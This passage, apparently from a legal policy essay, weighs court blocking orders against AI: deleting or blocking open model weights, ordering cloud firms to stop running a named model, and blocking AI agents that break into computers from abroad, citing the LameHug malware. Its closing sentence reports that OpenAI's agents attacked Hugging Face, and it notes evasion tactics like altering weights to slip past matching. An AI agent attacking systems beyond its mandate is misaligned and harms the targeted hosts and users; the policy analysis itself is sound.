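A blocking order can slow the spread of open weights during the first hours after publication. The files for a leading model are very large, and most people get them from a few well-known hosts. A judge could order a domestic host to delete the files and internet providers to block foreign hosts. The studies that Danaher and colleagues reviewed suggest that deletion is more useful than blocking. Digital film revenues rose by 6.5% to 8.5% when the American authorities shut down Megaupload, which stored pirated films itself. Kino.to only linked to films elsewhere, and new linking sites soon replaced it after the German authorities closed it.

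But anyone who has a copy of the weights can upload it again, perhaps through BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers and so leaves no central host to receive an order. The pirate libraries that Mohr describes, such as Z-Library and Anna's Archive, have survived prosecutions and domain seizures this way, with far less money than some AI companies have.

Internet providers cannot stop a downloaded model from running. Few people own enough chips to run the largest models, so the remaining intermediaries are the companies that rent chips out. A judge could order a domestic cloud company to stop running a named model. To comply, the company would have to look at what its customers were doing, and a customer could alter the weights slightly so they no longer matched the forbidden file. Blocking would work better against public services built on the model, which have to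 be easy to find to attract customers.

### Software that attacks from abroad

Every case so far in this section involves local users who want to reach a service. An AI agent that breaks into computers does not need such users because it opens the connection itself, and its victims would want the block to work.

Internet providers can drop traffic from an attacker's address, and already do during some attacks. But an attacker can change addresses in minutes, or work through computers it has already infected inside the country. Those computers belong to the providers' own customers, so blocking them would disconnect customers such as a dentist's office or a school. If an agent attacks from a server rented from a domestic cloud company, an order to that company would work better than a block.

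Blocking is more useful if the attacking software depends on something at a fixed address. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described a malicious program, LameHug, that sent requests to a language model hosted on Hugging Face and ran the commands it got back. A provider could have disabled that program by cutting its connection to Hugging Face, but that would also have cut off every researcher who used the site. Hugging Face could have cancelled the attacker's account without affecting other users. If the attacker ran its own copy of the model on a server abroad, providers could block that server with much less disruption to others, at least until the attacker moved it.

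A system like the Premier League's would suit this better than an order naming fixed addresses. A judge could set the criteria in advance, let investigators add an attacker's servers as they appeared, and make each entry expire after a few days so that the block did not affect the next customer at that address. But even with a deadline as short as Italy's, a block cannot start until somebody has noticed the attack and identified its source. OpenAI took days to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.
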